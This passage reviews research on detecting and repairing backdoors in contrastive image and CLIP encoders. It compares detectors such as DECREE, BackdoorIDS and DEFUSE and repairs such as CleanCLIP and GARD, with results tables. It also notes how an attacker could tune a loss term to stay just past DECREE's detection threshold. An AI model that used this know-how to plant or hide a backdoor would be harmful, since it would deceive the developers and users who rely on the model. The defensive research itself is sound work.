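Li and colleagues also found that trigger images were much closer to one another than clean images within any class were. The average distance between trigger images was 0.0 on a normalised scale, compared with at least 0.56 for each clean class. The zero probably marks the scale's minimum rather than identical embeddings.

A tight cluster can still overlap with the target class. Suppose clean target-class embeddings lie at distance r from the centre of the class, in unrelated directions. Two of them are then about √2 r apart. Now place a tight cluster of trigger images at distance d from the same centre, in another unrelated direction. By Pythagoras, its distance from a clean target-class image is

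√(r² + d²)

If d equals r, this is also √2 r, so the trigger images are as close to a clean truck as other clean trucks are. If d is smaller, they are closer. However, almost all of a trigger image's nearest neighbours are other trigger images. The entanglement ratio is measured from clean images, so it reflects the overlap but not the tight cluster that the trigger images form.

When poisoned images form a dense cluster that isn't clearly separated from the rest of their class, detectors that rely on separation may find no clear boundary, but detectors that measure local density may still find the cluster.

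### Why older detectors miss poisoned images

Many detectors designed for labelled data rely on poisoned examples being easier to learn or forming a separate cluster. Li and colleagues found both signs in training on labels. The loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases almost to zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace.

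A likely reason is that the trigger is enough to predict a label but not to find a picture's partner view. Poisoned pictures in the same batch all share the trigger, so the encoder needs the rest of each picture to tell them apart.

The table shows the share of poisoned or trigger images that each of two detectors caught on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the examples whose loss falls fastest. SCAn looks for classes whose embeddings seem to be a mixture of two groups.

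| Detector and setting | Trained on labels | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, flagging 1% of pictures | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, flagging 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |
| SCAn, whole-picture trigger, 2% false alarms | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch trigger, 2% false alarms | 85.5% | 76.7% |

The loss is of some help in detecting poisoned pictures in contrastive training. When Anti-Backdoor Learning flagged 5% of the pictures, it caught 39.6% of the poisoned ones and only 4.8% of the clean ones. Li and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate mainly to the low poisoning rate, but random flagging would have caught only about 5% of the poisoned pictures. SCAn's results depended heavily on the trigger, and with a patch it did nearly as well on the contrastive encoder.

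A third method, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups and flags the class whose groups are most clearly separated. Even with labels for every image, it gave the target class a lower score than some clean classes, which is consistent with the overlap between poisoned and clean target images.

Other detectors examine the classifier that a user builds on the encoder. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small pattern that sends every picture to one class and reports a backdoor when its score exceeds 2. For contrastive encoders, the average score was 0.72 with the whole-picture trigger and 1.09 with a patch, so it missed both. For networks trained on labels, the scores were 1.47 and 4.57. It missed the whole-picture trigger there too, so some of these failures come from the trigger rather than from contrastive training.

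### Changes near the target without a trigger

Attackers want the encoder to treat ordinary inputs as it did before the attack, and researchers usually check this with average accuracy. Chen and Zhu (2026) looked for changes in how the encoder treats inputs that have no trigger but are related to the target, in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*. Their main tests used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text using a CLIP text encoder. The existing Rickrolling attack fine-tunes that encoder so that a chosen character in the prompt produces a particular style, such as black and white.

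They measured the drift of a prompt x between the clean and backdoored encoders as

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

The test used 120 prompts for black-and-white pictures, worded in various ways, and 120 prompts with neutral words such as "photo". None contained the trigger. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 in an attack that targeted blurry pictures and 1.5 in one that targeted dogs.

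The drift also changed the generated pictures. In one example, the backdoored system generated a colour picture for the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat". Chen and Zhu generated pictures from both systems with the same random seeds and scored them with a separate, clean CLIP model. For black-and-white prompts, the similarity between picture and prompt fell by 0.10, or about a third, in the most extreme cases, while it barely changed for neutral prompts. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Earlier work on the attack had reported only a small drop in the average score, from about 0.30 to 0.28. General test sets contain few prompts about the target style, so their average can hide a large drop on those prompts.

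The attack that targeted dogs had no significant effect on the similarity scores of related prompts (p = 0.83). The evidence is weak for Chen and Zhu's argument that it still caused serious failures in the worst cases. At the 5% mark, the losses were 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for others. At the 1% mark, other prompts did slightly worse than dog prompts.

Their explanation is that prompts close in meaning pass through the encoder in similar ways, so a change made for the trigger spreads to its target's neighbours. Write Δ(x) for the difference between the backdoored and clean embeddings of x. For a prompt that differs from x₀ by a small amount δ,

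Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + Jδ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the change varies around x₀. An attack can leave x₀ itself almost fixed while a large J displaces its neighbours. Chen and Zhu found that the change varied more sharply around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones, and mostly along a few directions.

A comparison with another attack, Textual Inversion, supports the role of the encoder's shared weights. Textual Inversion trains only the vector for one placeholder word and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. It caused almost no difference between the black-and-white and neutral prompts.

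Chen and Zhu also tested an image encoder that had learned a backdoor from data poisoned by Noisy Alignment. The target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, and unrelated pictures drifted less than either. This result is harder to interpret, because two separately trained encoders can differ by a rotation even without a backdoor. The researchers removed the rotation by aligning the encoders on the unrelated pictures, which would tend to make their drift look small. Comparing two clean encoders in the same way would show how much of the pattern comes from the alignment.

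### DECREE's search for a small pattern

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) argues that backdoors are harder to detect in CLIP than in ordinary classifiers because CLIP relies on similarity alone, so a small trigger can shift the embedding a long way. A large shift should make detection easier if the defender knows the trigger, but the defender usually doesn't, and an encoder has no list of classes to check one by one.

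Checking a classifier built on the encoder doesn't solve this problem. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor in an encoder, using a picture of the digit one as the target. Neural Cleanse gave a house-number classifier built on that encoder a score of 2.18, just above its detection threshold. Classifiers for STL-10 photographs and traffic signs, built on the same encoder but with no class for the attacker's target, scored 1.23 and 1.49, below the threshold.

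Their own method, DECREE, therefore searches the encoder directly. It looks for the smallest pattern that makes all pictures have nearly the same embedding. For a picture x, a pattern t and a mask m with values between 0 and 1, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) x + m t

DECREE adjusts m and t to minimise the sum of the mask while keeping the average cosine similarity between altered pictures above 0.99. In the paper's equation, a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, so minimising the mask would enlarge the pattern. To match the stated aim, the version here uses 1 for the pattern and 0 for the original pixel.

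Finally, DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest possible size for that kind of input and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. A clean encoder usually needs a larger mask to bring the embeddings of unrelated images close together, because it has no region of embedding space where a small mask can do this.

To run the search, the user needs the encoder's weights and a collection of unlabelled pictures, but does not need to know the trigger or target. The pictures don't have to come from the original training data, and in one test, 50 gave nearly the same result as 1,000. The search took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

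Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and 2 of the 111 clean ones. All three backdoored encoders it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions instead of one image. The researchers suggest that using several captions makes the cluster less concentrated, which fits the average cosine of 0.78 that Carlini and Terzis found with varied captions.

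The test set favoured DECREE because it included only strong backdoors. For attacks with an image as the target, the researchers kept only encoders with at least 99% attack success. For attacks with captions as the target, they required a z-score above 2.5. In separate tests, DECREE missed the patch attack of Saha and colleagues and CTRL, with a pattern size of about 0.23 for both. The patch attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in those tests. CTRL uses a faint trigger that covers the whole picture, so DECREE's search for a small pattern is poorly suited to detecting it.

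An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a term to the training loss that pushes trigger images apart. Feng and colleagues tested this with different weights on the extra term:

| Weight | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Pattern size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 76.2% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 73.0% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 72.5% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 72.1% | 0.276 |

They conclude that it is difficult to evade detection and keep a high success rate. The table shows a trade-off, but they tested nothing between 0.5 and 1, where the pattern size crosses the threshold. An attacker could probably keep the pattern size just above 0.1 and still succeed more than 70% of the time.

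The DECREE tests do not show whether the method can detect a working backdoor whose trigger differs from picture to picture. DECREE tried one such trigger with BadEncoder's method, measured about 10% success, and inferred that these attacks hardly work on encoders. But GhostEncoder later succeeded with such triggers on the same kind of photographs.

### Density in the training data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, look for poisoned pairs in the training data instead of testing a finished encoder. Their method is for a developer who has the whole dataset and controls training. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate, or whether the data is poisoned at all.

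The developer trains CLIP on the suspect data and then looks for images whose embeddings have unusually distant neighbours. Let d_k(q) be the distance from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. One of the scores they use, the simplified local outlier factor, is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q)/d_k(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours. If d_k is 0.9 for q and 0.6 for each neighbour, the score is 1.5, which suggests an outlier.

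Another score, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local dimension of the data. The local dimension is D if the number of images within distance r of a point grows like r^D. In five dimensions, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The same difference in distance then counts as much stronger evidence of an outlier, because the number of neighbours grows quickly with distance.

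Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have much sparser surroundings than clean ones, and that these general-purpose scores detect them with high accuracy. Even the distance to the k-th neighbour could outperform detectors designed for backdoors. Scoring the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions takes about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, or one processor-hour. Training a model on that dataset took Carlini and Terzis about 100 processor-hours on older hardware, so most of the computing time goes to training the first model and then a replacement on the filtered data.

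Poisoned images can have sparse surroundings and still form the tight cluster that Li and colleagues found, if the detector draws its possible neighbours from a small sample. When 0.01% of the images are poisoned, a random batch of 2,000 contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away. At the 1% rate that Li and colleagues used, a batch of the same size would contain about 20 poisoned images, and their surroundings would look dense.

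The SLOF score also depends on the number of poisoned images in the comparison set. If a poisoned image has at least k other poisoned images close to it, its neighbours are about as tightly packed as it is, and its score is near 1. A detector that works at a low poisoning rate could therefore fail at a higher rate, or at the same rate in a larger comparison set.

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the densest clusters. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, a loose setting removed 96.6% of the poisoned pictures and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time after retraining. A stricter setting removed 80.1% of the poisoned pictures and 0.4% of the clean ones, and the attack succeeded 43.8% of the time.

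A high detection rate can also leave enough poison for the attack to work. With 5% poison, the strict setting caught 97.8% of the poisoned pictures, but about 55 remained and the attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time after retraining. With 1% poison, a slower clustering method caught 99.6% of the poisoned pictures with no false alarms, but it took an hour and a half on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10 seconds for the faster method.

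### BackdoorIDS and gradual masking

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one image at a time. The user needs only that image and the ability to run the suspect encoder, so the method suits someone who has downloaded an encoder and has no access to its training data.

BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 squares and masks them one at a time in random order, computing an embedding at each step, until three quarters are masked. If the image has a trigger, the embedding should barely change at first, because the encoder responds mainly to the trigger. Once the masking disables the trigger, the embedding should jump to a position that reflects the rest of the image. The embedding of a clean image should change more smoothly.

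BackdoorIDS detects the jump by clustering all the embeddings and flagging the image if they form more than one cluster. The clustering radius is the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings, multiplied by a constant. Suppose the constant is 50. If the first five embeddings of a trigger image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, and a jump of 0.3 creates a second cluster. If those of a clean image are 0.004 apart on average, the radius is 0.2, and the image's smaller steps stay within one cluster.

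The researchers tested four attacks in which the attacker trains or edits the encoder. Drupe, the only one new here, is designed to make the embeddings of trigger images hard to distinguish from those of clean images. BadCLIP is the version by Liang, Zhu and colleagues.

| Attack | Trigger images flagged | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
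| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Drupe | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 85.3 (caption score) | 68.7 (caption score) |

BackdoorIDS caught more trigger images in every case than the two other detectors in the comparison. Its main weakness is false alarms, which lower clean accuracy because every flagged clean image counts as an error.

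False alarms are an even greater problem when triggers are rare. In the tests, 5% of the images had a trigger. At that rate, 1,000 images would produce about 48 correct alarms and 245 false ones with the vision transformer. If only one image in 10,000 had a trigger, about one alarm in 2,700 would be correct. A user could run a slower check on flagged images, but rejecting all of them would discard many clean images. Huang, Li and colleagues report that other settings bring false alarms close to zero and still catch more triggers than the competing methods.

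Image compression can also defeat the method. With BadCLIP on the vision transformer, detection failed completely below a JPEG quality of 40 out of 100. The researchers think heavy compression removes fine details from these larger images. With BadEncoder, detection declined only slightly, at a quality of 20, and they attribute this decline to the trigger no longer working.

The method depends on the trigger controlling almost the whole embedding. This is plausible for BadEncoder, where Feng and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 for trigger images. It is less certain for encoders that learn a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned pairs. At an average cosine of 0.78, hiding other parts of the picture may change the embedding noticeably from the start, which would widen the radius and make the later jump harder to detect.

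### Comparing encoders and checking the text

A trigger image's embedding may look normal by itself but not match what the picture shows. *The Platonic Defense* looks for this mismatch by giving the same picture to the suspect encoder and to several encoders the user trusts, such as DINOv2. A small network learns from clean pictures which embeddings normally occur together. It outputs a score, called the energy, that is low when the suspect encoder's embedding fits the others and high when it doesn't. The user needs the suspect encoder's outputs, some clean pictures and the trusted encoders, but no labels or training data from the supplier.

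The paper proves that, with an ideal energy function, mismatched embeddings have a higher average energy than matched ones:

average energy when mismatched − average energy when matched ≥ I(suspect; trusted)

The term on the right is the mutual information, which measures how much information the trusted embeddings give about the suspect one. In this theorem, "mismatched" means that the suspect embedding comes from a different, randomly chosen picture. If a backdoor moves the embedding of a cat photograph all the way to the dog embeddings, the result resembles such a mismatch, but an embedding moved only part of the way may not. The method also depends on the trusted encoders being clean, because encoders trained on the same poisoned web data might respond to the trigger in the same way.

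Checks on image embeddings can miss a backdoor planted in learned prompts, as in the attack by Bai, Gao and colleagues. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes the trigger in such attacks as changing the target class's text embedding while leaving the image embedding largely unaffected, although both embeddings contributed to the attack by Bai and colleagues. A detector for classifiers with learned prompts therefore has to compute the text embeddings that the prompts produce for each image.

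## Tests of prevention and repair

A defence can also test how a backdoor works. If the backdoor works because training has associated the trigger with the target, removing that association should return trigger images to roughly the embeddings they would have without the trigger. A fall in the attack success rate is weaker evidence, because an image can leave the target class while its embedding remains far from the one it would have without the trigger.

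### Keeping the link from forming

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are methods for training on data that may contain poisoned pairs. Both rely on the image and caption in a poisoned pair matching poorly early in training. For example, the embedding of a cat photograph with a trigger is not close to that of a caption about dogs until the encoder has learned to respond to the trigger.

RoCLIP separates images from their own captions. As *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* describes it, the method matches each image to the most similar caption in a random pool. With u_i as the embedding of image i, the replacement caption is

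v*(i) = the caption embedding v in the pool with the highest cos(u_i, v)

The contrastive loss then pulls u_i towards v*(i) instead of the image's own caption. For the cat with the trigger, the most similar caption in the pool is probably about a cat, so the loss no longer links the trigger to dogs. Ordinary images also get approximate captions in place of their own, so the encoder learns less from each pair.

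*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) lists RoCLIP's results on a million pairs, 150 of them poisoned. Attack success fell from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 9.60% to 6.63% on ImageNet and from 34.90% to 30.14% on CIFAR-10. The model lost almost a third of its ImageNet accuracy, so it may have failed to learn the trigger partly because it learned less overall. Comparing it with an undefended model trained only until it reached 6.63% on ImageNet would help separate this effect from that of the defense itself.

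SafeCLIP delays learning from suspicious pairs instead of changing their captions. It first trains the image encoder mostly to match images with altered copies of themselves, and the text encoder mostly to match texts with reworded copies. It then computes the cosine similarity of each image with its caption and fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. Pairs that probably belong to the curve with the higher average form the safe set, and only these pairs enter the image-text loss. The safe set grows as training continues. This resembles ordinary similarity filtering, except that the scores come from encoders that have had little chance to learn the backdoor.

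Both methods need control of the whole training run, so they can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Why clean data may not remove a backdoor

The obvious repair for a finished model is to continue training it on clean image-text pairs. A linear encoder shows why this can fail. Let Gx be the embedding of image x, as in the earlier analysis of poisoned pairs, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of clean image i. One training step with step size η changes G by −η Σ g_i x_iᵀ, so the embedding of the trigger r changes by

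ΔG r = −η Σ_i g_i (x_i · r)

If no clean image contains anything like the trigger, every x_i · r is zero and Gr doesn't change, however long training lasts. In a deep network, the same weights process triggers and ordinary objects, so clean training will disturb the trigger's embedding somewhat, but the loss doesn't specifically reward removing it.

CleanCLIP adds two losses to ordinary fine-tuning:

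L = L_CLIP + λ (L_image + L_text)

L_image is a contrastive loss between an image and an altered copy of it, and L_text is the same kind of loss between a caption and a reworded copy. With these losses, each encoder relearns which of its own inputs are similar, independently of the other encoder. This should weaken an association that exists only between a trigger and a caption.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared CleanCLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on the same backdoored CLIP models, using the same learning rate and 500,000 clean pairs. On a vision transformer, CleanCLIP's extra losses cut the success rate of an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image from 75.71% to 0.12%, but cut that of the BadCLIP attack of Liang, Zhu and colleagues only from 89.61% to 77.48%. On a ResNet-50, BadCLIP's success rate was much lower with CleanCLIP than with ordinary fine-tuning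 (19.97% compared with 89.68%), but BadVision's was higher (28.74% compared with 11.49%). The extra losses often weaken the backdoor, but how much depends on both the attack and the network.

CleanerCLIP also modifies the text data, adding captions with small, deliberate changes of meaning. This should make it harder for the encoder to keep a fixed connection between a trigger and a target. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense* reports that CleanerCLIP lowered the average success of four conventional attacks from 98.41% to 24.19% on STL-10, while clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.35%. The paper's figures for competing defences need some caution. Against BadCLIP, it gives CleanerCLIP exactly 19.87% on both of its datasets and Perturb and Recover exactly 30.40% on both, and separate tests would be unlikely to produce identical results.

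### Choosing the clean data

Hossain and colleagues tried to make fine-tuning more efficient by selecting which pairs to use. They use the suspect CLIP model to list the objects in a picture, then a separate segmentation model to find each one. In their example, a poisoned model lists "umbrella" first for a picture of a boat that contains the trigger, but the segmentation model finds no umbrella, so they mark that label as suspicious. They record which other labels appear in such pictures and choose clean pairs that give those labels more weight.

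Hossain and colleagues mainly tested a visible patch as the trigger, and they repeated the repair with three other triggers, one of them nearly invisible. They trained the smaller model from scratch on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and fine-tuned the larger model, OpenAI's CLIP, on poisoned data. They repaired the smaller model with 100,000 clean pairs and the larger with 250,000.

| Model and defence | Attack success | ImageNet accuracy |
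|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no defence | 99.94% | 19.04% |
| Smaller model, CleanCLIP | 10.60% | 18.10% |
| Smaller model, selected pairs | 9.70% | 19.42% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, no defence | 94.60% | 58.40% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, CleanCLIP | 17.00% | 57.00% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, selected pairs | 13.87% | 58.20% |

On the smaller model, the other three triggers succeeded between 8.43% and 12.30% of the time after repair. These results show that moderate amounts of clean data can remove most of a patch backdoor. Hossain and colleagues did not test the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so the results don't show that selecting the pairs helped. The selection step also needs pictures that contain the trigger, so it would have nothing to find if a defender had only clean pictures. To test its detection rate, the researchers added the trigger to 500 or 1,000 pictures themselves, and the step caught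 between 87.4% and 90.1% of them.

### GARD's search for sensitive directions

GARD addresses the problem in the linear example by creating images that move the embedding in the way a trigger would. The defender needs the model's weights and 20,000 clean ImageNet pictures, each with a caption made from its class name, but doesn't need to know the trigger or target. For each batch of clean images, the method works as follows:

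1. It searches for a faint change across the whole picture that moves the embedding as far as possible from its original position. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of the full range.
2. It searches separately for a 32 × 32 pixel patch, placed in the centre, that also moves the embedding as far as possible.
3. It updates the weights so that both altered pictures return to the embedding of the clean one, while images still match their captions.

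The search in the first two steps maximises 1 − cos(f(x′), f(x)), where x is the clean picture and x′ the altered one. The third step minimises

L = L_CLIP + 0.8 L_whole + 0.8 L_patch

where L_whole and L_patch are the averages of 1 − cos(f(x′), f(x)) for the two kinds of alteration. Training treats f(x) as fixed, so the altered picture has to move back to the clean one.

In the linear encoder, the small change that moves an embedding furthest is the one that G stretches most. If the backdoor has made Gr unusually long, a search run without knowledge of the attack will tend to find something like r. Wang and colleagues checked this on two backdoored models whose target was "mushroom", using 256 pictures of other things. The BadVision trigger covers the whole picture, and on that model the whole-picture search raised the probability of "mushroom" by 30.61 percentage points, compared with 0.03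 for the patch search. BadCLIP uses a small patch in the corner, and on that model the patch search raised the probability by 3.43 points, compared with 0.11 for the whole-picture search. In both cases, the search that matched the type of trigger raised "mushroom" more than any of the other 999 classes. The BadCLIP search did so even though its patch was in a different place from the real trigger and had four times the area.

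This table shows results for a vision transformer after repair. "Plain patch" is an attack with a fixed yellow square. Negative numbers in the last column mean that accuracy rose.

| Defence | Clean data | Plain patch | BadCLIP | BadVision | Points of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500,000 pairs | 44.1% | 89.6% | 38.1% | 3.6 to 4.9 |
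| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 31.5% | 77.5% | 18.4% | 5.1 to 6.3 |
| Perturb and Recover | 500,000 pairs | 41.2% | 19.6% | 11.8% | 5.4 to 9.4 |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 6.1% | 4.7% | 55.7% | 2.6 to 4.2 |
| GARD | 20,000 images | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | −0.4 to 0.9 |

Perturb and Recover pushes the model's embeddings away from their positions in the backdoored model and uses the ordinary CLIP loss to restore the match between images and captions. InverTune first estimates the attack's target and reconstructs a trigger.

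GARD also brought attack success below 1% for three other attacks on the vision transformer and for all six attacks on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 lost up to 6.2 points of clean accuracy, so the repair can reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 ImageNet pictures, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.92% of the time after CleanCLIP and 99.86% after Perturb and Recover. These two methods clearly depend on their data, but the size of the dataset may not be the only reason they failed. The ImageNet captions are mostly identical apart from the class name, so they provide little training signal for a text loss. GARD needs its 20,000 pictures too. When it had only 1,000, BadVision still succeeded 87.59% of the time and BadCLIP 14.62%.

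### From a successful repair to the mechanism

Wang and colleagues measured embeddings as well as labels, comparing each picture with a copy carrying the trigger. For BadCLIP, repair raised the average cosine between the two from 0.309 to 0.993, or from about 72 degrees apart to about 7. The attack success rate fell from 99.94% to 0.82%. These results are consistent with the shift in embeddings causing the wrong labels.

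For BadVision, the average cosine between the embeddings of trigger images and their clean copies rose only from 0.548 to 0.817, leaving them about 35 degrees apart, but attack success fell to 0.63%. Adding the trigger pattern may cause some of the remaining shift even without a backdoor, since optimised noise also moves embeddings in clean encoders.

Even a complete recovery would not prove that GARD had removed the specific link the trigger relies on. The method trains the encoder to ignore a wide range of patches and faint patterns, so the trigger might simply lose its effect along with the others. Comparing the model's response to a harmless sticker before and after repair would help distinguish these cases, because a targeted repair should leave that response mostly unchanged.

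Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the link by removing parts of GARD's loss. Without the patch term, BadCLIP's success rate after repair was 99.84% and BadVision's was 0.97%. Without the whole-picture term, the rates were 0.31% for BadCLIP and 36.63% for BadVision. Removing both terms leaves ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 pictures, after which the rates were 99.90% and 73.87%. General retraining therefore can't explain the recovery, and the repair has to cover the kind of change that the trigger makes. Conventional adversarial training, which uses only whole-picture changes, left BadCLIP with a 76.58% success rate on a ResNet-50.

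Their diagnosis of InverTune gives the clearest evidence that the target matters. InverTune works in stages:

- It finds a patch that disrupts many pictures.
- It takes the class that the patch most often produces as the target.
- It reconstructs a trigger for that class and then adjusts the parts of the network that respond to it.

Wang and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with a pattern covering the whole picture but kept "banana" as the target. InverTune misidentified the target as "screen", and its repair reduced attack success only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When they supplied the correct target and changed nothing else, success fell to 3.45%. Clean accuracy was 54.59% in both cases. The 69-point difference in attack success must therefore have depended on a connection to "banana" that the first repair left in place.

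These tests show little about how a backdoor first formed, since GARD repaired both models trained on poisoned pairs and models whose encoder the attacker had trained directly. An attack's initial success rate also does not reliably predict whether it will survive repair. BadEncoder and BadCLIP both succeeded more than 99% of the time before repair, but ordinary fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 0.12% and BadCLIP's only to 89.61%.

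A repair can also look successful on one task and fail on another. After Perturb and Recover, BadCLIP succeeded 19.59% of the time in zero-shot classification but 99.34% of the time in image-text retrieval. Wang and colleagues don't define success for retrieval, and it may be easier for the attacker to achieve. Even so, developers of search systems can't assume that a low attack success rate in classification also holds for retrieval.

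### Removing suspicious regions from the input

Some defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged. Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning trains a small set of extra vectors that enter the image encoder alongside the picture. Its loss rewards correct classification of a few clean labelled pictures and pushes the encoder's internal features away from their original values. This should keep the features that help classify clean pictures and remove those that respond only to a trigger. The user still needs access to the inside of the model.

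CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense*, needs only the model's embeddings and similarity scores. It tries to find the trigger in each picture and paint over it. First it masks one square of the picture at a time and records how far the embedding moves. A segmentation model then outlines the objects or marks in the most sensitive squares. For each outlined region s, an image generator or a simpler filling method replaces the region with plausible background, which gives a new picture x_s. The score is

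score(s) = α ‖f(x_s) − f(x)‖ + β × (average drop in similarity to the captions that best matched x)

where α and β set the weight of each part. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method keeps the painted version. For a cat with a trigger for "dog", covering the trigger should move the embedding a long way and sharply reduce its similarity to "dog".

Covering the main object in an ordinary photograph, such as a dog, would also produce a high score, because the score measures how much a region affects the encoder's output. This may explain why CLIPGuard reduces clean accuracy. Its thresholds also depend on the dataset, so a user with no examples would have trouble setting them.

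The tests used CLIP encoders trained on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned. On STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate of four conventional attacks from 98.41% to 3.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. Against BadCLIP, the attack success rate fell from 98.23% to 3.34% and clean accuracy from 88.60% to 81.67%. Processing took about 0.16 seconds per image.

On larger pictures, the average for the conventional attacks fell from 98.07% to 4.18%, but it isn't clear which dataset was used. The paper describes Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, but its tables are labelled ImageNet. A clean accuracy of 58% before the defence would be surprisingly low for ten easy classes. The paper also reports two different clean accuracies, 52.37% in one table and 58.37% in another, for what appears to be the same test.

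One of the attacks places misleading words in the picture, which can fool an unmodified CLIP model, so it isn't a backdoor. CLIPGuard reduced this attack's success rate on STL-10 from 95.34% to 4.98%. This confirms that CLIPGuard can find influential regions, but also means that a successful repair doesn't prove the model had a backdoor. Removing a trigger shows that it was necessary for the error, but doesn't change the encoder's association between the trigger and the target.

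### Regenerating the image from its embedding

DEFUSE tests whether an embedding still describes the picture it came from. The defender adapts a ready-made image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so that it produces pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. Its training uses clean pictures from 900 ImageNet classes. For a new picture x, the generator G receives only f(x) and produces a new picture G(f(x)). A trusted encoder φ, in this case DINOv2, then compares the two:

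s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(G(f(x))))

DEFUSE flags the picture if s(x) is below a threshold, 0.1 by default. The generator should produce another cat from a clean cat photograph. If the trigger has moved the embedding to "banana", the generator should produce a banana or something meaningless, and the score should be low. DEFUSE compares the pictures using DINOv2 because two pictures of cats can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

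Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE against seven attacks. The share of trigger images it caught ranged from 75.5% for CTRL to 98.0% for Carlini and Terzis's patch attack. For BadCLIP, it caught 92.2%, and 83.2% of the images it flagged had the trigger. Detectors that failed in these tests scored close to what guessing would achieve if half the images had a trigger, which suggests the test set was split evenly. If so, DEFUSE also flagged about 19% of clean images in the BadCLIP test. At that rate, if one image in a hundred had a trigger, only about one in twenty flagged images would have it.

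The generator can also clean pictures by adding some noise and then removing it, after which the user classifies the result. Attack success fell from 95.2% to 8.0% for the patch attack and from 88.9% to 0% for BadCLIP. But the model then assigned most of the trigger images to other wrong classes. It classified only 22.0% and 28.4% of them correctly, far below its clean accuracy of about 60%.

### Correcting an embedding with trusted encoders

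*The Platonic Defense* can correct an embedding as well as detect that it doesn't fit those of trusted encoders. The correction needs a second training objective. Let z be the suspect encoder's embedding of a clean picture and let R be the trusted encoders' embeddings of the same picture. A network D receives R and a noisy copy of z, and learns to recover z by minimising

L = average of w ‖D(z + noise, R) − z‖²

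where the weight w depends on the amount of noise. When a trigger image arrives, the network moves its embedding in small steps towards values that fit R. The correction needs no more data or access than the detector does.

Across seven attacks on an image-only encoder, the average attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on trigger images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.47%. For two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to 0%, with 54.80% accuracy on trigger images and 64.03% on clean ones.

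These recoveries are large, but they are weak evidence on whether a backdoored embedding still contains the original content. The trusted encoders also process the image, and D could reconstruct most of what a classifier needs from their outputs alone. To test this, researchers could replace the suspect embedding with random numbers before the correction. If accuracy stayed the same, the recovered content would have come from the trusted encoders.

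In a harder test with four trusted encoders, the attacker could corrupt some of their embeddings. When the attacker corrupted one encoder's embeddings, the attack success rate stayed at 0% in three of four cases but reached 25.7% when that encoder was SigLIP 2. The rate rose to 70.3% when both SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 were corrupted, and to 100% when all four were. Adding encoders therefore helps less if the correction relies heavily on one of them.

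### Attacks designed to survive the defence

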